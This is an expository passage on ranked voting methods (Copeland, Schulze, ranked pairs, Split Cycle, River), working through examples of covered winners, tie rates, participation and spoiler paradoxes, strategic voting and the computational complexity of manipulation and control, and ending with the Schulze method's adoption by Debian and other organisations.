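Copeland's method is much easier to explain than the Schulze method. Officials can publish the result as a league table, and voters can check it by counting victories. Copeland's method also always elects a member of the Smith set. If there are m candidates and s of them are in the Smith set, each member beats all m − s outsiders and so scores at least m − s. An outsider loses to all s members and can score at most m − s − 1, however many points a tie is worth.

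If no pair ties, Copeland's method also elects only uncovered candidates, which the Schulze method does not guarantee. Candidate y covers candidate x if y beats x and everyone whom x beats. Fishburn and Nicholas Miller proposed that winners should always be uncovered. A Copeland winner x is uncovered because any candidate who covered x would have all of x's victories plus one over x, and so a higher Copeland score.

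A Schulze winner can be covered. In the election with the contest between a and d reversed, d beats only b, while c beats both b and d. So c covers d, yet the Schulze method elects d. In the original election, c does not cover d, because d also beats a and c does not.

The difference comes from path length. An uncovered candidate can reach every other candidate through at most two victories. If y beats x but does not cover x, then x beats some z whom y does not beat, so x reaches y through z. The Schulze method allows paths of any length. In the reversed election, d's only path of victories to c is d, b, a, c, which has three steps.

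Ranked pairs and minimax can also elect a covered candidate. Take the same directions, with these margins:

| Victory | Margin |
|---|---|
| a over c | 11 |
| b over a | 9 |
| c over b | 7 |
| d over b | 5 |
| a over d | 3 |
| c over d | 1 |

All three methods that use margins elect d. Here c not only covers d but also beats b by more than d does.

Whether this is a fault is debatable. Supporters of c can say that c beats d and every candidate that d beats. Supporters of d can answer that d's worst defeat is by 3 votes and c's is by 11. Holliday (2025), in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method*, adopts a condition that would rule out d in this example, but calls it "plausibly the least normatively compelling" of the conditions he uses. The objection to d is based on the number of victories, regardless of how small the defeats are. If it matters more to avoid a large majority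 against the winner, d is the better choice.

### How often Copeland's method leaves a tie

With four candidates and no tied pairs, Copeland's method always gives a tie for first place when there is no Condorcet winner. The six contests produce six victories, and no candidate has three, since that would make them the Condorcet winner. If fewer than two candidates had two victories, the total would be at most 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5, so at least two candidates must have two each. With three candidates and no Condorcet winner, the contests must form a cycle in which each candidate has one victory, so all three tie.

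Larger fields make a sole winner possible. Richard Darlington, in *Minimax is the best electoral system after all* (2016), generated 10,000 elections without a Condorcet winner for each number of candidates, with 75 voters who rated the candidates at random:

| Candidates | Elections in which Copeland's method left a tie |
|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 100% |
| 5 | 87% |
| 6 | 76% |
| 7 | 67% |
| 8 | 60% |
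| 9 | 55% |
| 10 | 50% |

If every ranking is equally likely, the share of elections with a Copeland tie does not shrink towards zero as the number of voters grows, because random ballots still produce cycles. Xia (2020), in *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?*, proved that under this assumption the frequency of Schulze ties falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of voters. With a hundred times as many voters, Schulze ties are about a tenth as common. In simulations by Holliday and Pacuit with 10 candidates and 5,001 voters, the Schulze method left a tie in only about 2% of elections. Across their simulations, the frequency of Copeland ties hardly depended on the number of voters or candidates.

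Results from real ballots differ because most real elections have a Condorcet winner. In the data set of *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), Copeland's method produced a tie in about 5% of all elections, but in 37% of those without a Condorcet winner. In 307 sets of complete rankings from PrefLib, an online collection of preference data, Xia found that Copeland's method tied in 2.6% of cases and the Schulze method in 6.8%.

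Tied pairs may explain part of this reversal, since some of the PrefLib sets have very few voters. Suppose x beats z, while y ties with both x and z. Copeland's method gives x 1.5 points, y 1 and z 0.5, so x wins alone. Under the Schulze method, x and y both win, because neither has a path victory over the other. PrefLib also includes rankings that do not come from elections, so these figures are weak evidence about large public elections, where tied pairs are rare.

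### Breaking ties by the smallest loss

Holliday proposes keeping the count of victories and adding a simple tie-break, which elects the candidate with the smallest loss among those with the most victories. He designed the method for elections like Alaska's, in which an earlier round reduces the field to four. He thinks clubs and committees can use complicated methods, but public elections need one that voters can understand.

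Holliday's method combines two measures of how close a candidate is to being a Condorcet winner. Copeland's method elects the candidate who needs the fewest contests reversed, and minimax elects the one who needs the fewest additional voters. In the 21-voter election, c and d each need one reversal, while a and b need two. Candidate d would need four additional voters to become the Condorcet winner, and c would need eight. Holliday's method therefore elects d, as does the Schulze method.

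Holliday proves that for four candidates whose margins all differ, this is the only method that meets five conditions. Copeland's method meets all but the one requiring a single winner. Darlington objects that Copeland's method would need a tie-break so often that adding one would produce an entirely different system. With four candidates and no pairwise ties, a tie-break would indeed decide every election without a Condorcet winner.

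The tie-break also leaves Copeland's method sensitive to narrow victories and to clones. If a beat d by one vote instead of losing by one, a and c would tie for the most victories, and a would win because it loses by 5 and c loses by 7. If two clones replaced c in the original election, the preferred clone would have three victories and win before the tie-break applied, although d wins when c is a single candidate.

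## Added voters and added candidates that change the winner

The Schulze method resists clones, but other additions can change its result in ways that are hard to defend. Adding voters who rank a candidate first can make that candidate lose, and a new candidate can replace the previous winner despite losing to them head to head. Every method that always elects the Condorcet winner has at least one problem of this kind.

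### Moulin's theorem

A method satisfies participation if no voter gets a worse result by voting than by staying home. Moulin proved in 1988 that, with four or more candidates, no method that always names a single winner can both satisfy participation and always elect the Condorcet winner.

The proof uses the fact that v cannot win if u beats v by a larger margin than that of u's worst defeat. Suppose v did win. Let d be the margin of u's worst defeat, and add d + 1 voters who rank v first and u second. Under participation, v must still win, since otherwise these voters would have kept their favourite by staying at home. But u still beats v and now beats every other candidate too, so u is the Condorcet winner, which contradicts v's win.

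Now take 15 voters:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | w, z, x, y |
| 3 | w, z, y, x |
| 5 | z, x, y, w |
| 4 | x, y, w, z |

Then add four voters who rank the candidates y, w, x, z:

| Contest | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|
| x over y | 9 | 5 |
| z over x | 7 | 3 |
| z over y | 7 | 3 |
| w over z | 5 | 9 |
| y over w | 3 | 7 |
| x over w | 3 | −1 |

Before the four voters arrive, w's worst defeat is by 3 and w beats z by 5, which rules out z. Candidate z's worst defeat is by 5 and z beats x and y by 7, which rules them out too, so w must win. After the four voters arrive, x's worst defeat is by 3 and x beats y by 5, which rules out y. Candidate y's worst defeat is by 5 and y beats w by 7, which rules out w. The winner must then be x or z, even though the four new voters prefer w to both. The Schulze method elects w before they arrive and x afterwards.

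Holliday and Pacuit doubt that participation is a reasonable demand when there are cycles. Their argument is easy to follow in an election where two new voters rank the candidates p, q, r, s:

| Margins before | Margins after |
|---|---|
| r over p: 7 | q over s: 7 |
| s over r: 5 | p over q: 5 |
| q over s: 5 | r over p: 5 |
| p over q: 3 | s over r: 3 |
| s over p: 1 | p over s: 1 |
| r over q: 1 | q over r: 1 |

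The second column is the first with p and s swapped and q and r swapped. A margin-based rule that treats the candidates alike and elects q before the two voters join, as the Schulze method does, must therefore elect r afterwards, even though both new voters prefer q to r. Their ballots also raised r's margin against s and lowered q's margin against p, and those contests decided the result.

Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Satisfaction of Voting Axioms*, studied how often a single voter would have done better to stay at home. In the model, an adversary chooses the voters' underlying preferences, and random noise then alters each ballot independently. For the Schulze method, ranked pairs, minimax and Copeland's method, the highest probability of such a case that the adversary can achieve falls in proportion to 1/√n as the number of voters n grows. *Semi-Random Impossibilities of Condorcet Criterion*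 (2021) studies Moulin's theorem and three similar conflicts in the same way, using likelihoods instead of the worst case.

Xia also checked 315 sets of complete rankings from real elections in PrefLib and found no violations under the Schulze method, ranked pairs or minimax. Copeland's method and instant-runoff voting each had one, and Black's rule, which uses the Borda count when there is no Condorcet winner, had two. These figures are reassuring about individual voters, who rarely change a result at all, but they do not cover groups like the four voters above.

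### Supporters who make their favourite lose

Positive involvement and negative involvement are weaker conditions than participation. Positive involvement requires that a winning candidate still win if new voters join who all rank that candidate first. Negative involvement requires that a losing candidate still lose if new voters join who all rank that candidate last.

The Schulze method violates both. Take 19 voters:

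| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 6 | s, p, q, x |
| 4 | p, x, s, q |
| 4 | q, x, p, s |
| 3 | x, s, q, p |
| 2 | q, x, s, p |

Candidate x is the only Schulze winner. Then two more voters arrive with the ranking x, p, q, s:

| Contest | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|
| x over s | 7 | 9 |
| s over q | 7 | 5 |
| q over x | 5 | 3 |
| s over p | 3 | 1 |
| p over q | 1 | 3 |
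| p over x | 1 | −1 |

Before the new voters arrive, x has a path victory over p, because the path x, s, p has a strength of 3 and no path from p to x is stronger than 1. Afterwards, the path p, q, x has a strength of 3 and no path from x to p is stronger than 1. So p wins, even though x has gained two first choices and now beats p directly. This happens because of the new voters' lower preferences. They ranked p above q, which strengthened p's path to x, and above s, which weakened x's path to p.

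A margin-based method that violates one condition also violates the other. If two voters with the opposite ranking, s, q, p, x, join the 21, the margins return to their original values, so adding these voters, who rank x last, makes x win again.

Holliday and Pacuit object to such a method mainly because, even if everybody votes sincerely, it is "responding in the wrong way to additional unequivocal support". They are less concerned that it rewards staying at home, since every reasonable method rewards some kind of strategic behaviour.

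### Spoilers who are not clones

Clone independence does not cover candidates who differ in obvious ways. Holliday and Pacuit give a simplified version of the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, with 100 voters:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 37 | Republican, Democrat, Progressive |
| 34 | Progressive, Democrat, Republican |
| 29 | Democrat, Progressive, Republican |

Instant-runoff voting eliminates the Democrat first and elects the Progressive. Without the Republican in the race, the Democrat would have beaten the Progressive by 66 to 34. The Republican therefore changes the winner, despite losing to the Democrat by 63 to 37 and not being a clone of either rival. The Schulze method elects the Democrat with or without the Republican, because the Democrat is the Condorcet winner.

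Holliday and Pacuit define two conditions that limit how adding a candidate can change the winner. Both apply when *a* wins without *b* in the race and more voters prefer *a* to *b* than *b* to *a*. Under stability for winners, *a* must still win when *b* joins. Under immunity to spoilers, *a* must still win unless *b* does.

Both conditions apply only when a majority prefers a to b. In the 21-voter election, adding b changes the winner from a to d, but neither condition forbids this, because b beats a by 5.

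If a had beaten d by one vote instead of losing by one, the Schulze method would violate stability for winners, because a would win without d in the race, but adding d would make d the winner even though a beats d.

A violation of immunity to spoilers takes five candidates. Start with four, whose margins are 15 for p over q, 13 for q over r, 11 for r over p, 5 for p over s, 3 for s over r and 1 for q over s. Candidate p wins. Now let e join:

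| Contest with e | Margin |
|---|---|
| q over e | 19 |
| p over e | 17 |
| s over e | 9 |
| e over r | 7 |

The path s, e, r, p now has a strength of 7, while no path from p to s is stronger than 5. Candidate s therefore wins, although p beats both s and e. Supporters of p would have good reason to complain, since p lost because of a candidate whom p beats by 17.

### Split Cycle

Holliday and Pacuit's Split Cycle method discards the smallest majority in every cycle. It satisfies both spoiler conditions and both involvement conditions. If a beats b, the victory survives and counts as a defeat of b exactly when its margin is greater than P[b,a], the strength of the strongest path from b to a. Otherwise, that path and the victory form a cycle in which the victory is a smallest majority, so it is discarded.

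For the 21-voter election, the path strengths computed earlier give the result at once:

| Victory | Margin | Strongest path back | Defeat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| d over b | 17 | 3 | yes |
| c over b | 9 | 5 | yes |
| a over c | 7 | 5 | yes |
| b over a | 5 | 7 | no |
| c over d | 3 | 5 | no |
| d over a | 1 | 3 | no |

Nobody defeats a or d, so Split Cycle elects both, the Schulze winner and the ranked pairs winner.

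Schulze winners are always Split Cycle winners. Suppose b defeats a under Split Cycle, so that b's margin over a is greater than P[a,b]. The direct link from b to a is a path, so P[b,a] is at least that margin. Therefore P[b,a] > P[a,b], and a is not a Schulze winner. It also follows that Split Cycle defeats cannot form a cycle, so some candidate is always undefeated. Holliday and Pacuit prove that ranked pairs winners are always Split Cycle winners too.

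The other guarantees have equally short proofs:

- **Stability for winners.** A new candidate b does not change any margin between the others and can only add paths between them. If nobody defeated a before, none of the old candidates does now, and b cannot defeat a because a beats b.
- **Positive involvement.** A new voter who ranks x first lowers every margin over x by 1 and lowers no path strength from x by more than 1. An undefeated x therefore stays undefeated.

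Holliday and Pacuit argue that counting only direct victories as defeats also makes results more legitimate, because it is hard to tell a candidate's supporters that their candidate lost to someone a majority liked less.

### The price in ties

Split Cycle needs a tie-break more often than the Schulze method. Holliday and Pacuit estimated its average number of winners in very large electorates, using 50,000 random elections for each number of candidates. The average was 1.01 with four candidates, 1.16 with ten and 1.62 with thirty. With ten candidates and 5,001 voters, Split Cycle left a tie in about 20% of random elections, ten times as often as the Schulze method.

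They also tested how often the Schulze method violates stability for winners when it excludes candidates who win under Split Cycle. They generated 10,000 elections for each combination of candidate and voter numbers, with every ranking equally likely, and selected those in which the Schulze method excluded a Split Cycle winner. With seven candidates and between 9 and 1,001 voters, the Schulze method violated stability for winners in more than half of the selected elections. When voters' rankings clustered around a common order, the share was close to 100% for seven candidates and 101 voters, although the two methods hardly ever differed in that model. For ranked pairs, the share was about 85% with six or seven candidates and 55 or 101 voters.

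Split Cycle and the Schulze method chose the same winners in each of 315 sets of real rankings from PrefLib. An organisation choosing between them is therefore mostly deciding which guarantee it wants for the rare election with a complicated cycle.

A supporter of the Schulze method can reply that an election is supposed to fill a post. The method nearly always names one winner, and one added ballot can settle any tie it leaves. Holliday and Pacuit proved that no method can have this advantage and also satisfy stability for winners if it elects the candidate with the smallest defeat in a three-candidate cycle. Reversing the two closest contests of the 21-voter election shows why. After the reversal, d beats b by 17, c beats b by 9, a beats c by 7, b beats a by 5, d beats c by 3 and a beats d by 1.

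- Without d, the others form a cycle in which a has the smallest defeat, so a wins. Since a beats d, a must still win when d joins.
- Without c, the others form a cycle in which d has the smallest defeat, so d wins. Since d beats c, d must still win when c joins.

Both a and d must therefore win. If ten identical voters replace each voter, every margin becomes ten times as large, so one extra ballot can no longer change which margins are larger, and the tie remains. Matthew Harrison-Trainor proved in 2020 that such patterns also persist in large random electorates.

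A later paper, *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting*, proves this conflict without the assumption about three-candidate cycles. It requires only equal treatment of voters and candidates and a slightly stronger form of stability. In 2024 Holliday proved a similar result for methods that use only the order of the margins by size. No such method can satisfy positive involvement, always elect a Condorcet winner when there is one, never elect a Condorcet loser, and let one added ballot break any tie. Minimax can elect a Condorcet loser, the Schulze method violates positive involvement, and Split Cycle can produce ties that one added ballot cannot break.

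Split Cycle's guarantees also protect less than they seem to if officials break ties by lot. In the earlier 19-voter election, x is the only Split Cycle winner. After two more supporters of x vote, x and p tie, so x's chance of winning falls from certainty to one half. A runoff would elect x, who beats p by 11 votes to 10. The guarantee that x stays among the winners is most useful when the tie-break uses voters' preferences between the tied candidates.

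### Candidates whom everyone ranks below a rival

A candidate is Pareto-dominated if every voter ranks the same rival higher. A newcomer of this kind seems especially unlikely to deserve any influence on who wins. Such candidates are easy to create for referendums, where anyone can copy a proposal and make it worse in every respect.

The nine-voter election from the first section, in which w loses to x, y and z, shows what such a copy can do. Let x′ join, with every voter ranking x′ below x:

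| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | x, x′, y, z, w |
| 2 | y, z, x, w, x′ |
| 1 | z, x, x′, y, w |
| 1 | w, x, x′, y, z |
| 1 | w, y, z, x, x′ |
| 2 | w, z, x, x′, y |

Without x′, the Schulze method elects x, y and z in a tie and puts w last. With x′, w is the only winner. This is because w beats x′ by 3, x′ beats y by 3, y beats z by 3 and z beats x by 3, so w has a path of strength 3 to every other candidate. The paths back to w have a strength of only 1.

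Any method that always chooses from the MinMax set, the union of the sets with the smallest worst defeat, must make the same switch. Before x′ is added, {x, y, z} has a worst defeat of −1, the smallest of any set. Afterwards, its worst defeat is 3, because x′ beats y by 3. Adding x′ to the set does not help, because w beats x′ by 3. The set {w} now has the smallest worst defeat, 1, so the MinMax set contains only w.

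This is a serious objection to the idea behind the Schulze method as well as to its details. The method keeps majorities against the winner small by choosing from the MinMax set, and in this example that choice lets w's supporters benefit from nominating a candidate whom nobody prefers to x.

Adding x′ also changes the result under Split Cycle, where w joins x, y and z as winners. Döring, Brill and Heitzig (2025), in *The River Method*, give examples in which adding a Pareto-dominated candidate changes the result under the Schulze method, ranked pairs and Split Cycle, even though all the margins differ.

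### How River avoids the problem

Jobst Heitzig first described River on the Election-Methods mailing list in 2004. Like ranked pairs, it skips victories that would complete a cycle, but it also skips any victory over a candidate who already has an accepted defeat. The one candidate left without an accepted defeat wins.

In the 21-voter election, River accepts d over b and skips c over b because b already has a defeat. It accepts a over c and b over a. It then skips c over d because that would complete a cycle, and d over a because a already has a defeat. The accepted victories form the path d, b, a, c, so d wins, as under the Schulze method.

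Döring and colleagues prove that a Pareto-dominated candidate never affects the result if all margins differ. Suppose every voter ranks x above x′. The victory of x over x′ is as large as a victory can be, so River accepts it first and then skips every other victory over x′. It also skips every victory of x′ over another candidate z. Everyone who ranks x′ above z also ranks x above z, so River considers x's victory over z first. There are two possibilities:

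- River accepts x's victory over z, or skips it because z already has a defeat. Either way, z has a defeat by the time x′'s victory comes up, so River skips that one.
- River skips x's victory over z because accepted victories already lead from z to x. They then also lead from z through x to x′, so x′'s victory over z would complete a cycle.

Candidate x′ therefore never helps or blocks anyone. If some margins are equal, the tie-break must place x's victory over z ahead of the victory of x′ over z. This happens automatically when one voter's ballot orders the equal victories. In the nine-voter example, River never accepts w's victory over x′, so w cannot reach the other candidates through x′.

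For River, a close relative of ranked pairs, it is feasible to find every candidate who wins under some order of the equal victories. *Conquering the Multiverse* (Malanowski, 2024) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for this and reduces the time for a single run of River from O(m⁴) to O(m² log m) with m candidates. *Cost-Free Neutrality for the River Method*, by Döring and colleagues, describes an algorithm that follows all the tie-breaks in one pass.

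River's result is easy to display because, with m candidates, it accepts exactly m − 1 victories, which form a tree with the winner at the top. Döring and colleagues applied River and ranked pairs to the 2004 results of the 14 baseball teams in the American League. River's tree has 13 links, while the ranked pairs diagram contains nearly every victory in the league. River's tree has a single path from the winner to each rival, which is enough to answer any objection based on that rival's direct victory over the winner.

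River is also subject to the conflict between stability and a single winner. When the two closest contests in the 21-voter election are reversed, River elects only d. Candidate a beats d and would win if d withdrew, so River violates stability for winners, as the Schulze method does.

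## Strategic voting and how hard it is to compute

The examples so far have mostly assumed sincere ballots. Suppose a voting rule always produces a single winner, at least three candidates can win, and no voter is a dictator. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved that some voter in some election can then get a winner they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

### A false ballot in the 21-voter election

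Two of the 21 voters rank the candidates b, a, d, c, and the Schulze winner is their third choice, d. If one of them submits a, b, c, d instead, b's margin over a falls from 5 to 3 and c's margin over d rises from 3 to 5. The path a, c, d now has strength 5, while the strongest path back, d, b, a, has strength 3. Candidate a wins alone, so the voter gets their second choice.

To achieve this, the voter has to rank a above b, their real favourite, and c, their last choice, above d. Either change alone would only make a and d tie.

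If this voter stayed at home, a and d would also tie, since the strongest paths between them would both have strength 4. So the honest ballot turns a tie into a win for d, even though it ranks a above d. Ranking b above a strengthens d's path to a, and ranking d above c weakens a's path to d.

The four voters with the ballot c, d, b, a prefer d to a, and they can respond. If two of them move d above c, d wins again.

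The same tactic works under ranked pairs, which elects a when everyone votes sincerely. If two of these four voters rank d first, d beats c by 1 and becomes the Condorcet winner. If only one does, c beats d and d beats a, each by 1, and d wins if the tie-break puts d's victory over a first.

### The ballot that settles a tie

Schulze's proof that one added ballot can settle any tie contains a recipe for finding useful ballots. Let w be one of the tied winners. Choose strongest paths from w to the other candidates so that they form a tree, then write a ballot that follows two rules:

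1. Rank w first, and rank every other candidate below the one just before them on the path from w.
2. If x has a stronger path back to w than y has, rank x above y.

The 23-voter election in which p and r tied shows how this works. There, r beats s by 9, p beats r by 7, s beats p by 7, r beats q by 5, s beats q by 3 and q beats p by 1. To make p win, start with the strongest paths from p, which are p, r and p, r, s and p, r, q. Rule 1 puts p first, then r, with s and q somewhere below. The paths back to p have a strength of 7 from s and 1 from q, so rule 2 puts s above q. The ballot is p, r, s, q, and adding it has this effect:

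| Rival | Path from p, before and after | Path back to p, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| r | 7, 8 | 7, 6 |
| s | 7, 8 | 7, 6 |
| q | 5, 6 | 1, 0 |

The two rules never conflict. Suppose rule 1 puts x above y because the path from w to y ends with the link from x to y. This link is at least as strong as P[w,y], which is at least P[y,w] because w is a winner. So x can reach w through y, and P[x,w] is at least P[y,w]. The path back to w therefore never gets stronger when moving down the ballot by rule 1, and it always gets weaker when moving down by rule 2. This means a cycle of required rankings could only use rule 1, which is impossible because the links that rule 1 uses form a tree.

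The new ballot agrees with every link in the tree, so all the paths from w become stronger by at least 1. For a rival g, let T be the group containing w and everyone whose path back to w is stronger than P[w,g]. Before the new ballot, no link into T is stronger than P[w,g], since the outsider at its start would otherwise belong to T. Rule 2 ranks all of T above everyone else, so every link into T becomes weaker. Candidate g is not in T, so any path from g to w has to use one of these links and is now weaker than P[w,g] was. Therefore w has a path victory over g.

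### From a proof to an algorithm

Parkes and Xia realised that this proof also solves the problem of a single strategic voter. A ballot without ties changes every margin by exactly 1, so it changes each path strength by at most 1. If w is not among the winners without this voter, some rival's path to w is at least 2 stronger than w's path to that rival, because the margins are all odd or all even. One ballot can then at best produce a tie. If w is among the winners, Schulze's ballot makes w the only winner. So the voter only has to count the other ballots, choose the tied winner they like most and follow the two rules.

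In the 21-voter election, the other 20 ballots leave a and d tied, so the voter who ranks the candidates b, a, d, c cannot make b the sole winner but can break the tie in favor of a. The strongest paths from a to the other candidates are a → c, a → c → b and a → c → d, and the strongest paths back to a all have a strength of 4. The recipe allows this voter to cast the ballot a, c, d, b, the same ranking as a's eight supporters.

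The test does not extend directly to two voters. An example by Parkes and Xia, with the candidates renamed, has these margins:

| Victory | Margin |
|---|---|
| w over y | 10 |
| x over y | 10 |
| z over w | 8 |
| y over z | 6 |
| w over x | 4 |

Candidates x and z tie, and two voters want w to be the sole winner. In path strength, w trails x by 6 to 4 and z by 8 to 6. Two ballots could close either gap, but w's path to z and x's path to w both use y's victory over z. If both voters rank w first, w beats x by 6 and z beats w by 6. For w to have a path victory over both, y's margin over z would have to be more than 6 to defeat z and less than 6 to defeat x, so no such pair of ballots makes w the sole winner.

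### Why a coalition can vote as a block

Gaspers, Kalinowski and colleagues solved the problem for coalitions of any size in *Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule* (2013). Their key step is to show that if a coalition can make w one of the winners, it can do so by casting identical ballots.

Suppose the coalition has made w a winner with a mixture of ballots, and every member then switches to the ranking that Schulze's two rules produce from the resulting election. All the members now support every link in the tree, so no path from w in the tree becomes weaker. For any rival g, let T contain w and every candidate whose strongest path to w is stronger than g's. No link into T from outside was stronger than P[g,w], and these links cannot become stronger because every member now ranks the candidates in T above the rest. Every path from g to w is therefore at most as strong as P[g,w] was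 before the switch, and w is still a winner.

With few candidates, the coalition can simply try every ranking. With many, it needs a way to find the common ballot without already knowing a successful mixture. The algorithm by Gaspers and colleagues sets a limit for each rival on how strong their path back to w can be if w wins. It starts with the present strength plus the number of coalition members, then lowers the limits wherever it finds a reason:

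- The limit for x cannot exceed the greatest strength that w's path to x could reach.
- If x would beat y by more than x's limit even with the whole coalition against it, y's limit can be no higher than x's.
- If w cannot reach x at the strength of x's limit without using a weaker link or a candidate with a lower limit, x's limit has to fall.

If a limit is below the current strength minus the number of members, w cannot win. Otherwise, the algorithm ranks the rivals from the highest limit to the lowest, making sure that each has a strong enough link from a candidate already on the ballot.

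In the example with w, x, y and z, a single voter can strengthen w's path to x to at most 5, so x's limit is 5. Candidate x beats y by at least 9 whatever this voter does, so y's limit is also 5. Candidate w can reach z only through y, so z's limit falls to 5 as well. But one ballot cannot weaken z's path to w below 7, so a single voter cannot make w tie. Two voters who both submit w, y, z, x can make w tie, and a third voter with the same ballot makes w the sole winner.

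In general, a coalition can make candidate w the sole winner exactly when a coalition with one member fewer could make w one of the winners. The last member casts Schulze's tie-settling ballot, which may have to differ from the others. Menton and Singh (2018), in *Manipulation and Control Complexity of Schulze Voting*, describe an election in which two voters must rank one pair of candidates differently to make their candidate the sole winner.

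The algorithm's running time grows with the largest margin, which is a problem when some votes carry very large weights, as shareholders' votes can. *A Note on the Complexity of Manipulating Weighted Schulze Voting* (2018) gives an algorithm that avoids this problem and runs in polynomial time for any number of candidates and weighted voters.

Preventing a win is also easy. Parkes and Xia show that k extra voters can stop a candidate from being the sole winner exactly when that candidate's lead in path strength over some rival is at most 2k. In the 21-voter election, d leads a and c by 2, so one extra voter with the ballot a, c, d, b can create a tie with d.

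Gaspers and colleagues point out that honest officials can use the same algorithm to work out whether ballots that have not yet arrived could still change the winner. The officials can announce the result as soon as the missing ballots can no longer change it.

### Ranked pairs and Copeland's method

Xia and colleagues proved in 2009 that, under ranked pairs, it is NP-hard for even a single voter who knows all the other ballots to determine whether any ballot they could cast would make a certain candidate win. The problem stays hard for any larger fixed number of strategic voters, and Parkes and Xia proved that preventing a candidate from winning is hard too. These results require the number of candidates to be unbounded, because with only four candidates, for example, a voter can try all 24 rankings.

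The 2009 proof covers both Tideman's original version and the version with a fixed order for equal victories. In the original, voters face an additional obstacle because even finding the winners is NP-complete. Brill and Fischer show that several known results about the hardness of manipulation follow from this.

A single voter can easily manipulate Copeland's method. They put their favourite first and fill the remaining places from the top, each time choosing someone who would not overtake the favourite from that position. This works because a candidate's score depends only on who is above them on the ballot, not on the order of those candidates.

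The problem becomes hard when the voters have different weights. Gaspers and colleagues report that it is NP-hard with only three candidates if the coalition is satisfied with a tie for first place, but takes polynomial time if the coalition wants a sole winner. A small election shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose the coalition has total weight W and wants w to win. Among the other voters, x and y tie, and each beats w by W. Every coalition member must rank w first, because otherwise w loses a contest and gets at most half a point, which is never enough. If they all do, w ties with both rivals and gets one point. If either rival beats the other, it gets a point and a half, so w can share the win only if x and y also tie. This requires dividing the coalition's weights into two groups with equal totals, and deciding whether a list of numbers can be divided in this way is a well-known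 NP-complete problem.

The Schulze method avoids this difficulty because a coalition that wants its candidate among the winners never needs to divide its votes.

| Method | Voters who are trying to make a candidate win | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Schulze | any number, with or without weights | polynomial |
| Ranked pairs | one, or any larger fixed number, without weights | NP-hard |
| Copeland | one | polynomial |
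| Copeland | several with weights, three candidates, a tie is enough | NP-hard |

### Adding and deleting candidates or voters

An organiser who cannot change any ballots may still be able to change which candidates appear on them or who casts them, which researchers call electoral control. Deleting voters models voter suppression, but adding voters models a registration drive, so control is not always malicious.

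In the 21-voter election, removing b makes a the Schulze winner, and removing a makes c the winner. With many candidates, such choices can be hard to find. Maushagen, Niclaus and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Completing the Picture of Control in Schulze and Ranked Pairs Elections*, bring the known results together. "Hard" here means NP-complete, and the organiser has a limit on the number of changes:

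| Action | Schulze, to elect someone | Schulze, to stop someone | Ranked pairs, either aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add candidates | hard | open | hard |
| Delete candidates | hard | polynomial | hard |
| Add or delete voters | hard | hard | hard |
| Bribe voters | hard | hard | hard |

Menton and Singh prove the result for adding candidates by turning a logical formula into an election. The organiser wants p to be among the winners. For each variable, the organiser can add a "true" candidate, a "false" candidate or both. Each clause has a candidate who beats p by 2, so p needs a path back that is at least as strong. Candidate p has a path of strength 4 to every added candidate, and each added candidate has a margin of 4 over the candidate for every clause that its value satisfies. For each variable, one further candidate beats p on path strength if the organiser adds neither value, and another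 does if the organiser adds both. The organiser can therefore make p a winner exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

Their proof for deleting candidates contained an error. Maushagen and colleagues found a two-clause formula that is satisfiable even though p cannot win the corresponding election. They repaired the proof by changing the numbers of votes, so the result still holds. They also proved that it is possible to determine quickly whether deleting candidates would keep someone from winning. It is not known whether this is also true if the organiser only wants to prevent a sole victory.

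The Schulze method is also vulnerable when an organiser can divide the candidates into groups for a preliminary round. Menton and Singh show that if a division exists that keeps a given candidate from winning, it is computationally easy to find. The organiser could instead divide the voters, which resembles gerrymandering, but it is computationally hard to find a division that makes a given candidate win or lose.

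Menton and Singh note that Copeland's method resists every standard type of control that aims to make a particular candidate win. Parkes and Xia add that Copeland's method is vulnerable to an organiser who adds or deletes candidates to prevent a particular candidate from winning.

There are 44 standard types of control, counting variations such as whether a tie is enough, and some are the same problem. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* compares them for seven rules, including all three discussed here. Two types coincide under a rule if the organiser can succeed at one in exactly the same elections as at the other. The paper found 64 new pairs that coincide and 1,901 that do not. It also proves that a type that aims to elect a candidate does not coincide with one that aims to stop a candidate under any rule. For the types that add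 or delete candidates or voters, the proof needs only an election with one voter and one candidate in which the organiser may change nothing. The candidate either wins or does not, so exactly one of the two aims succeeds.

When two types coincide, a proof that one is hard applies to the other too. But two types that differ may still be equally hard.

### How much protection hardness gives

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a typical election may still be easy to manipulate. Parkes and Xia acknowledge this and cite a 2008 result by Xia and Vincent Conitzer that covers both ranked pairs and the Schulze method. According to that result, a coalition can tell with high probability whether it will succeed from its size alone, which leads to a fast way of finding the ballots it needs to cast.

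Ordinary elections are also too small for the hardness to matter. With ten candidates there are 3,628,800 possible ballots. At the speed Schulze measured for ranked pairs, a laptop could try all of them in about eleven seconds. Maushagen and colleagues cite a 2013 proof by Lane Hemaspaandra and others that manipulation, bribery and control are all feasible for both methods when there are few candidates, regardless of the number of voters.

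Parkes and Xia reply that a barrier that holds only in the worst case is better than none, and that in 2012 nobody had studied typical cases of bribery or control. But their recommendation of ranked pairs matters little for an organisation with ten candidates, because its voters could find a useful insincere ballot by trial and error under either method.

Lack of information is a more practical obstacle to strategic voting than computational difficulty. All these results assume that the manipulators know every other ballot. In the 21-voter election, the false ballot changes the winner only because the other 20 voters leave a and d tied. A voter with only an opinion poll cannot know about such a tie.

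## Use in practice, and how often the choice of method matters

The members of Debian, a volunteer project that produces a version of the Linux operating system, adopted the Schulze method in June 2003 by 144 votes to 16. Gentoo, a smaller Linux project, adopted it in May 2005. Schulze lists many later adopters, including the software projects Ubuntu and KDE in 2008, the Pirate Party of Sweden in 2009 and the Pirate Party of Germany in 2010. Silla, a Spanish town of about 20,000 people, adopted the method for its referendums in February 2016.

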